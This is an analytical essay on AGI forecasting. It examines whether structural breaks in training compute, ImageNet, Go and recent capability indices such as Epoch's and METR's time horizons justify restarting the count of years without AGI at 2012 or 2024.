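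The rule about aims is the easiest to apply, because aims are public. It also gives the least support to a restart, partly because wanting to build AGI does not make it possible. Davidson dates the aim of building AGI to the beginning of the field and defines the start-time as the point when serious efforts began. A stricter version would require well-funded companies with AGI as their stated purpose, which gives a start-time of 2010, when DeepMind was founded, or 2015, when OpenAI was founded.

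Generality separates AGI from other AI, so a jump in generality is a natural starting point for the new regime. GPT-3 is the obvious candidate because a single trained model could translate, answer questions and write simple code, and its users could see this within weeks. Even so, datscilly posted two counts on LessWrong in August 2020, after GPT-3 had appeared, and the later one started in 2012 or 2013. Generality also comes in degrees. The transformer gave researchers one design for many tasks, GPT-3 gave them one trained model for many tasks, and ChatGPT introduced the public to such a model.

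No rule selects only one of 2012, 2017 and 2020. For first-trial probabilities of 1/20 or lower, the choice among them changes the ten-year forecast by at most six points, so a forecaster can use 2012, which requires the weakest assumption about where AGI will come from, with little effect on the result. A forecaster can also test any rule by applying it to more recent developments. If the transformer was a large enough change of method to restart the count, the reasoning models of 2024 may have been one too, and starting at the end of that year gives a ten-year forecast of 32% for a first-trial probability of 1/20. Someone who accepts 2017 but rejects 2024 should be able to explain the difference.

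## Whether AI progress shows a statistical break around 2010

If deep learning began a new regime, the change should be visible in measurements as well as in histories of the field. Economists have standard tests for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a data series, such as a new growth rate. The longest AI series is the compute that researchers used to train their systems. A few records of what AI systems could do also go back before 2010.

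### How to test for a break

A quantity that grows by a steady percentage forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, whose slope is the growth rate. To test for a break at a particular date, an analyst fits one line to the whole record, then fits separate lines to the years before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more freedom to follow noise in the data, so the analyst must test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

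The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It uses the ratio

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)]

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters in each line (two, a level and a slope). Suppose that 40 observations give an S₁ of 12 and an S₂ of 9.6. Then F is 4.5. If there was no break, F would exceed 3.3 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would report one.

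Chow's test assumes that the analyst chose the date before looking at the data. Trying every date and keeping the best makes a large F more likely to arise by chance. Richard Quandt proposed using the largest F across all dates, and Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large it tends to be when there is no break. For a search over the middle 70% of the record, the threshold rises to about 5.9, so the 4.5 in the example is no longer convincing. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, they find the dates that leave the smallest total error, then test whether adding another break improves the fit more than would be expected by chance.

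A test for a break at the start of deep learning needs the stricter threshold, because forecasters chose 2012 as the date only after AlexNet had won that year's ImageNet competition. Even a positive result doesn't show that the change was sudden, since two lines also fit better than one when growth speeds up smoothly.

### Training compute before and after 2010

Sevilla and colleagues provide the main historical evidence. Systems in their milestone dataset had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the best earlier performance. They also had to be notable, for instance with more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. Those criteria are hard to apply to new work, so the researchers relied on their own judgment for systems from 2020 onward.

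They counted only the compute for the final training run, left out a few systems with unusually low compute, and fitted a line to the logarithm of compute in each period. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated each fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data, multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
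| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

At the first rate, compute grows about fifty-fold in a decade. At the second, it grows about two-million-fold. (In a more detailed table, the researchers give 77 regular-scale systems for the years from 2010, with a narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months.)

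Sevilla and colleagues did not run a formal break test, but the intervals they report are enough for a rough one. The growth rates before and after 2010 are 0.17 and 0.63 orders of magnitude a year, and the difference is about four times its standard error. That is large enough to count as a break whether the analyst fixed the date in advance, which requires about two standard errors, or searched for it, which requires about three.

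The record contains only 19 systems from the 58 years between 1952 and 2010, but adding missing systems seems unlikely to remove the break. On the fitted line, compute rose by about ten orders of magnitude over that period. At the later growth rate, it would have risen by 37. The researchers also expect a larger dataset to slightly lengthen the early doubling time and shorten the recent one, which would widen the gap.

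As a check, they looked only at systems that set a new record for compute. Record compute doubled every 19.9 months before 2009 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. The second figure comes from only seven systems, and its interval runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months, but it still lies below the interval for the earlier period.

### Why 2010 and not 2012

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of the field, not by searching for the best-fitting date, and then checked whether the choice mattered. Splitting the data in 2012 instead gives doubling times of 19.6 months before and 5.7 months after, almost the same as with the 2010 split. They also report no noticeable jump in compute at the transition.

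With either split, the earlier and later fitted lines cross around 2009, so a model in which growth changed without a jump would put the break slightly before both split dates. The true date could easily be a few years off, because the calculation uses rounded figures and individual systems lie far from the lines. Still, the compute data don't support the idea that AlexNet itself started the faster growth.

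### OpenAI's faster estimate

OpenAI had already reported a break in 2018. Its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually cited as *AI and Compute*, used 15 systems to estimate that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. An addendum the next year covered ten older results, beginning with the perceptron in 1959, and put the earlier doubling time at about two years. The estimates for the older results are meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

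The two studies agree about the years before deep learning but not about the years since. A doubling time of 3.4 months means compute grows more than elevenfold a year, compared with about fourfold for Sevilla and colleagues. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to a separate group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used roughly a hundred times as much compute as other systems of their time. An analyst who fits one line through both groups mistakes the jump between them for faster growth. In Sevilla and colleagues' data for the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, compute doubles every 3.7 months with the groups combined and every 4.5 months for the regular-scale systems alone.

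They acknowledge that there may have been only one trend, which slowed after 2017. They prefer two trends because the single trend failed to predict what came next and because the large systems reflected a sharp change in funding. But they are not confident of the distinction, and later data give more reason to doubt it. OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase in compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. In a more recent list from Epoch AI, the increase is only about 1,400-fold, a doubling time of nearly six months.

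The discrepancy may depend on whether the count includes the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to generate training data. It also changes how AlphaGo Zero compares with GPT-3, which needed only 1.5 times as much compute on the older figures but almost 500 times as much on the newer ones. A growth rate that depends on one or two systems can change drastically when somebody revises an estimate. The break around 2010 is much less sensitive to such revisions, because it appears in a fit to dozens of systems and doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero.

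In the addendum, OpenAI's researchers also found that AI winters and periods of excitement seem to have had only a small effect on training compute, although people usually describe investment in AI as a series of booms and busts. On this measure, the growth since 2010 differs from both the earlier periods of excitement and the winters between them. The older estimates are too few and too rough to rule out modest swings.

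### What later data show

The faster growth in training compute has continued. Epoch AI gives a headline growth rate of 4.4-fold a year for its list of 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025, although the regression on the same page gives 4.7-fold (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2). Sevilla and colleagues' doubling time of 5.7 months is equivalent to 4.3-fold a year. For the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with an interval from four to six.

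In May 2024, Epoch AI also searched for breaks within the deep learning era. The analysts compared a single exponential trend with one that changes slope, one that both changes slope and jumps, and one that accelerates smoothly. For the models with a break, they tried many dates and kept the best, requiring at least ten systems on each side. They compared the models mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower is better.

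For notable models as a whole, a single trend did about as well as any alternative. The best model with a change of slope had a BIC six points worse and beat the single trend in only 42% of resamples. Its break could have come at almost any time between late 2013 and late 2023. A conventional chi-squared test for the same break gives a p-value of 0.011, but that test assumes the date was chosen in advance. Searched tests are meant to correct for choosing the date from the data.

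Compute for the ten largest models at any given time shows a clearer break, but it is a slowdown. With two versions of AlphaGo excluded, allowing the slope to change improves the BIC by 21 points, and a difference of ten usually counts as very strong evidence. The best-fitting date for the change is the start of 2018, and growth after it is about 4.2-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold for the whole period. Anyone who restarts the count in 2017 because of the transformer can point to a break in compute near that date, but growth slowed there.

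Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that training compute grew quickly before 2018 because earlier experiments had been small compared with the computers available. Researchers could scale up once they saw that deep learning benefited from more compute. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. If this is right, some of the rapid growth in training compute after 2010 was a one-time adjustment.

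None of this tests the 2010 break directly, because the analysis begins in that year. According to the same analysis, growth clearly differed before and after 2010, but the longer record might also fit a smooth acceleration. A forecaster can therefore accept that growth became much faster and still doubt that any single year marks the start of a new regime.

### A break in spending

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers got more compute mainly because computers improved, so the cost of a typical training run probably changed little. After 2010, training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year. Hardware improving at the old rate accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of nearly three came from using more chips and running them longer and more efficiently.

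Spending on hardware for training could rise only as fast as researchers learned to use it. According to OpenAI, few researchers trained on graphics processors before 2012. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results in its sample used one to eight of them, and by 2016 large experiments used 10 to 100. New methods then let researchers divide the work among many more chips.

Recent figures show the same division. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these imply that compute grows about fivefold a year, the rate Epoch reports for large language models since 2020. Most of the growth therefore still comes from higher spending. Other measures of investment, and counts of research papers, have also risen in the deep learning era, but apparently nobody has run a comparable test for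 a break around 2010 on them.

### Image recognition around AlexNet

Forecasters care more about what AI systems can do than about inputs such as spending on compute. The usual evidence for a break in capability is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which AlexNet mislabeled 16.4% of the images. The best entry had mislabeled 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence for AI forecasts, asked how many years of earlier progress this represented. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three answers, because the result depends on how one measures error:

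| Measure of progress | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage mislabeled | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 0.0033 | 0.022 | 6 |

In the first row, the error rate fell by 9.4 points, which is almost four years of progress at the earlier rate. The fall took one year, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts prefers the other two measures because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. All three results are below the ten years that the group requires for a large discontinuity.

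The trend before AlexNet comes from just two contests. A line fits any two points exactly, which leaves no residual error for estimating chance variation, so no test for a break is possible. AlexNet's lead could have looked much larger or smaller if the contest had started five years earlier.

The years after AlexNet are better evidence of a regime change than AlexNet itself, because slow progress could have resumed after a single good entry. The winning ImageNet error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives for the better human annotator. Errors fell by about 40% a year between 2012 and 2015, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. This looks like a faster rate of progress as well as a jump, though the earlier rate is based on a single year's change.

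The Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots contest results for object detection (locating things in a picture) and finds that accuracy was flat for years before it started climbing in 2012 or 2013. Only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012, but they did so much better than the others that almost everyone had switched a year later. The author judges the change by eye, without a statistical test.

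The same post describes a similar rise in speech recognition. Machine translation is harder to judge because the main annual contest changed its test texts every year. The change in translation came later anyway. Google replaced its older system with a neural network in 2016.

### Chess and Go

Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds steady, roughly linear progress, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts looked for jumps above the trend and did not formally test for a change in slope, but nothing in its account suggests a faster pace after 2010.

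The one exception came in 2008, when the leading rating moved about four years ahead. The association had just put some programs on a faster computer, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, had appeared at the same time. Rating lists that had not changed their hardware also recorded a large gain, though a smaller one. An analyst who knew only the Swedish ratings might have mistaken the effect of the faster computer for a change in progress.

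Chess is a useful comparison because its leading programs did not use deep learning until near the end of this record. Chess programs kept improving at about their old pace, so AI did not speed up everywhere around 2010.

Go programs went through several changes of method, and their progress was less regular. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, tracks their results in public games against people, starting in 1989. From about 2000 to 2006, computers kept getting faster, but Go programs improved little because they could not use the extra power to search better. In 2006, programmers introduced UCT, a way of choosing moves by playing out many random games, which let programs benefit from more power again. Late in 2014, programmers began to try deep networks, which were very effective.

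Ratings from an online server where Go programs play each other show the same changes. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump with deep learning in 2016. The jump appears on the full 19×19 board but not on the small 9×9 board. The server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so its ratings can't show whether the improvement was sudden or had built up over those years.

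Hardware accounts for some of the gain. In a Go event in November 2014, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. Less than a year later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. There is a good case that progress in Go shows a break, but the break came around 2015 and combined a new method with much more hardware.

The longer history of computer Go also makes the break look less abrupt. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to advance from beginner to superhuman play, passing the beginner level before 1987 and the best human players in 2017. Deep learning contributed only in the last few years of that period. But early ratings are unreliable because programs rarely played in human tournaments, so it is hard to tell how far they were from superhuman play when deep learning arrived.

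Capability in these fields changed at different times, mostly when researchers adopted deep learning: around 2012 for images, about 2015 for Go, and 2016 for translation. This timing supports the view that the method mattered, but it also means that an average over many tasks would probably have shown a gradual acceleration through the 2010s instead of a break in one year. The sample is also biased toward deep learning, since people remember the fields it transformed. Few other capability measures span 2010, partly because researchers retire a test once systems master it.

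### From a break in compute to the chance of AGI

A break in compute does not imply a break in capability. In Go, for example, compute kept growing from 2000 to 2006, but programs had no good way to use it. Researchers would not spend heavily on extra compute until something made it worthwhile. Deep learning is the obvious candidate, and if that is right, the rise in spending after 2010 is indirect evidence that the returns to compute had improved.

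The break in spending is better evidence that deep learning was useful than that it raised the annual hazard of AGI. Companies spend more when a larger system is likely to give better results in image recognition, translation or some other profitable task, and they can be right about those tasks even if the same methods would never lead to AGI.

A forecaster who already counts compute should also avoid counting this break twice. In Davidson's compute model, each 1% increase in compute is a trial. At Sevilla and colleagues' growth rates, each year before 2010 contains about 39 trials and each year after it about 147. The model therefore gives recent years nearly four times as much weight without restarting the count of trials or assuming that each trial has become more likely to succeed. To justify discarding the earlier failures as well, the forecaster needs evidence that a 1% increase in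 compute is now more likely to produce AGI than it was before, and faster growth in compute isn't evidence of that.

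## Whether progress changed pace again after 2020

The break around 2010 was in how much compute developers used. For recent years, researchers also have broad measures of what AI systems can do, and two of the main ones began rising faster in 2024. If a change of pace is a reason to restart the count, forecasters may have reason to restart it again from 2024.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, are hard to use for long trends because models tend to master each one within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out. Its Epoch Capabilities Index puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, chosen so that the model's expected score is as close as possible to

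1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the analysts fit all the results together, they can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) at 150.

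To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they met, and chose the one with the smallest squared error, April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, about 90% faster.

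The evidence for this break is moderate. The Bayes factor for two lines over a single line is 5.7, so someone who began with even odds would end up 85% confident in the break. The 90% interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The comparison also leaves out smooth exponential growth. Epoch AI had acknowledged, when presenting the method behind the index, that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single breakpoint.

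The individual scores suggest that the slow rate before the break is an average of a fast period and a near-standstill. From December 2021 to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose from 109 to 126, or about 13 points a year. It then rose by less than one point in almost a year. Progress after April 2024 was only a little faster than progress in 2022. The early scores are very uncertain, though, and Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

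Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up in one step or gradually.

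The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI had just one year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimates the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The faster pace has therefore continued beyond the period covered by the data in which it was first detected.

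### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long a model can work on its own, since models usually finish much faster than people.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and published doubling times for both sets:

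| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The 2019 figure for the new tasks uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

These windows overlap, so the table is not a test for a break. The 196-day figure already includes the fast recent years, so growth before 2024 was slower still. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, METR's original report noted that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points. Later models kept up that pace, which is better evidence for a break than finding one only after all the data are in.

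The choice of tasks has a large effect on the measured growth rate. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made growth look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their mix of difficulty. It has measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimates the rest.

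In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's success rate against task length. Its software had penalized steep curves, which raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Horizons doubled six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the trend still holds. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

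Most other reasonable choices would also lower the newest horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in March, but leaving out the tasks METR has made public reduces it to about seven.

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models reliably. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert lists several newer models without a horizon. METR's series therefore supports a speed-up in 2024 but can't show whether the pace changed again in 2026.

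### Explanations for the 2024 speed-up

Reasoning models are the leading explanation for the acceleration. They are trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers) and spend longer thinking. These two changes arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and the three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming.

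But progress in non-reasoning models had also sped up. In Epoch AI's September data, their record score rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year. The best-fitting break also comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Reasoning can explain much of the later progress, but probably not the whole change in 2024.

Larger training runs are a less convincing explanation. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains from reasoning models had come largely without larger runs. Faster revenue growth gives developers more money for compute, but most of the increase in growth came after the change in pace it would have to explain. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at the leading companies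 at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in early 2026.

Developers did change how they divided their compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold before it matches the original total, but it can do this only once. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute. If that is right, the fast pace since 2024 is partly a one-time adjustment, and forecasters should not project it over decades.

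The apparent speed-up could also come from how progress is measured. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where equal steps in the score need not be equal steps in ability. If the upper part of the scale were stretched, steady progress would look like an acceleration. Time horizons are measured in real units, but going from one hour to two may not be as hard as going from one minute to two.

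Because the index and the horizons agree, the speedup is less likely to be purely an artifact. But this support is weaker than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on the kinds of task that developers have trained their models to do. There is good evidence that progress sped up on tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that it did on the other tasks AGI would have to do.

### Evidence for a further speed-up in 2026

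Epoch AI's public scores show little sign of another break. All 13 record-setting reasoning models scored within about two points of a single straight line. The record rose by about 15 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025, and at about the same rate over the next six months.

The best evidence for a further speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, with access to confidential data and the scores of unreleased models. In their main estimate, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes this estimate in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

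It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly through its use as an assistant to human researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a very uncertain estimate of about 80% for AI's share. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

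METR concedes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that other ways of analyzing the data give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4 times.

Anthropic may have improved faster than the field partly because it was catching up. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best model was three points behind the record at the end of September 2025, and Claude Fable 5 held the record by June 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by almost 16 points in that time, while the overall record rose by 12.5.

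The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see no change of pace except a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said the size of the effect is hard to determine.

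A further speed-up at Anthropic is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence that the whole field has sped up again is weak.

### One regime or several

If a forecaster accepts 2024 as the start of a new regime, the record is less than three years long. With a first-trial probability of 1/20, starting the regime at the end of 2024 instead of the end of 2012 raises the forecast probability of AGI within ten years from 23% to 32%.

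The larger problem is that the same rule will keep producing new start dates. October 2025 would qualify if METR's finding held for the whole field, and some people already favor 2017 or 2020. A forecaster who restarted at the end of 2012, 2017, 2020 and 2024 would never have counted more than five failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/20, five failures lower the ten-year forecast only from 34% to 29%. If breaks kept coming at that rate, the forecast would never fall below 29%, even after a century without AGI.

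A forecaster who rejects 2024 as the start of a new regime needs a reason that doesn't also rule out 2012. The reason could be the size of the change. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, training compute grew nearly four times as fast after 2010 as before, while Epoch AI's capability index rose less than twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But compute and capability are different quantities, and no comparable index of general capability goes back before 2010. A cutoff between the two ratios would also look chosen to get the desired answer.

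The relevance argument is a better reason to discard earlier years, because it excludes only those whose methods could not have produced AGI. Under this rule, the count restarts when the methods that could work change, not when progress changes speed. Reasoning models are language models with additional training, so they build directly on the previous decade's work.

That keeps 2012 and excludes 2024, but the forecaster can no longer justify starting in 2012 by faster progress. They have to argue instead that earlier methods were hopeless, which is difficult because the build-up to AlexNet was gradual.

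Faster progress can raise the forecast even if the start date stays at 2012. If the annual hazard was 2% and rises in proportion to the pace of progress, a speed-up of 1.85 times raises it to 3.7%, and the chance of AGI in ten years goes from 18% to 31%. This is a bigger change than moving the start date to 2024 makes, but it requires that the gains in mathematics and programming carry over to tasks whose results a computer can't easily check.

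## Whether a few years of data can outweigh decades

Critics of a restart object that the 14 years since 2012, or the six since 2020, can't outweigh seventy years of failure. The objection combines four complaints: the recent failures are too few, forecasters chose the date after seeing the results, the benchmarks that show recent progress overlap with one another, and AI has had too few regimes for anyone to know how much they differ.

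### What fourteen failures rule out

If AGI has a constant probability p of arriving each year, the probability of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For any higher p, the probability of n years without AGI would be below 5%.

| Count starts at the end of | Years without AGI | Upper bound on the annual hazard | Chance of AGI in ten years at that hazard |
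|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 4.2% | 35% |
| 2012 | 14 | 19% | 88% |
| 2020 | 6 | 39% | 99% |

The long record excludes very optimistic forecasts, while the short ones exclude almost nothing.

A forecaster also needs a prior to turn a record into a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared priors that statisticians use to express ignorance. After 20 trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability per trial ranges from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on the prior. After ten trials, it can be as high as 23.8%.

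Laplace's uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior are both supposedly neutral. Both give a probability of 1/2 on the first trial, but the Jeffreys prior uses half a virtual success instead of one. Counting from 1956, the uniform prior gives a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years and the Jeffreys prior gives 6%. Counting from 2012, they give 40% and 23%, and counting from 2020, 59% and 38%. The gap between them grows from six percentage points to 21 as the record gets shorter.

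Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what the forecaster knows. In their example, doctors have given a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients without a serious reaction. That record alone gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centered on that rate lowers the bound to 0.11%. Restarting the record at the deep learning era likewise makes the forecast depend mostly on the prior, which is acceptable if the forecaster has good reasons for the prior and states them.

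They also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate. The newborn daughter of one of the researchers was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, but their best estimate gave 5.3%. For AGI, a high estimate of the hazard is cautious for someone preparing for its arrival, but not for an investor who loses money if it comes late.

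The long record also has a weakness, because its 4.2% bound assumes that the hazard was the same in 1957 as in 2026. If the hazard has been twice as high since 2012 as before, the bound on today's hazard is 7.0%. If it has been ten times as high, the bound is 14%. Critics of a restart therefore have to argue that the early years are comparable to recent ones, not just that there are many of them.

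Even with seventy comparable years of data, a forecast would still depend heavily on the prior, because seventy years without AGI are only 1.9 times as likely if the annual chance of AGI is 0.1% as if it is 1%. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low forecast. In his framework, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 would come mainly from an expectation, held before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

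### A date chosen after the results

Forecasters chose 2012 because of what happened in that year and afterwards, but a search for an impressive period will usually find one, even if nothing has changed. Suppose progress has averaged 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for fifty years, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between years, and the underlying rate has never changed. Of the ten five-year blocks in that record, the fastest will average about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year by luck alone. An analyst who tests each block at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks significantly fast.

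A restart allows less choice than this, because the period has to end in the present. But the forecaster can still choose the start date and the measure of progress. For example, progress sped up around 2012 in image recognition but not in chess.

The standard correction for searching over dates is to demand stronger evidence, which raised the threshold for Chow's test from 3.3 to about 5.9 in the earlier example. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests for a break at an unknown date as one of the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

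Averaging over possible dates also corrects for the search. Suppose a break could have come in any of fifty years, all equally likely beforehand. The data fit a break in the best year 100 times as well as they fit no break, and they fit each of four neighboring years 50 times as well. The other 45 years fit so badly that they add almost nothing. The evidence for a break at some unknown date is the average over all fifty years:

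(100 + 4 × 50)/50 = 6

A forecaster who started with even odds is now 86% confident of a break. Someone who considered only the best year would be 99% confident.

The remaining 14% of the probability is on the hypothesis that nothing changed, which pulls the estimated pace back toward the long-run average. This is useful because searching for a break exaggerates both its size and the evidence for it.

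*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) applies this approach to many series at once, allowing for a possible break in each series at each date. The prior divides its weight between a break of exactly zero and one clearly different from zero, so the method tends to dismiss weak apparent breaks. Without better information, users can give each candidate a 50% chance of being real. For one annual AI series over seventy years, that implies 35 expected breaks, so a forecaster who thinks regime changes are rare should start with a much lower probability.

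This complaint is more serious for some series than for others. The 2010 break in training compute is large enough to pass the stricter test, but AlexNet's jump can't be tested. If a forecaster chose 2012 as the date of the break, any later years they had not yet seen are a fair test of whether the faster pace would last, and those data need no correction.

### How many observations forty benchmarks make

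Forecasters sometimes defend short records by pointing to the number of benchmarks. Five years of results on forty benchmarks would count as two hundred observations only if each benchmark's departures from its trend were independent of the others'.

Suppose instead that these departures have an average correlation of ρ between any two benchmarks. If a single benchmark's growth rate has a variance of σ², the average over m benchmarks has a variance of

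σ² (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

The average of m independent benchmarks would have a variance of σ²/m. The m correlated ones are therefore worth only

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size, and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation | Effective size of 10 benchmarks | Effective size of 40 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

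The correlation is probably high in AI, because developers test the same models on most benchmarks, use similar chips and copy one another's methods. When companies began training models to reason, scores in mathematics and programming rose together. If that was a one-time gain, it counts as one event, however many tests it affected. Epoch AI can also summarize a model's results on many benchmarks with one number, which would work poorly if the scores didn't largely move together.

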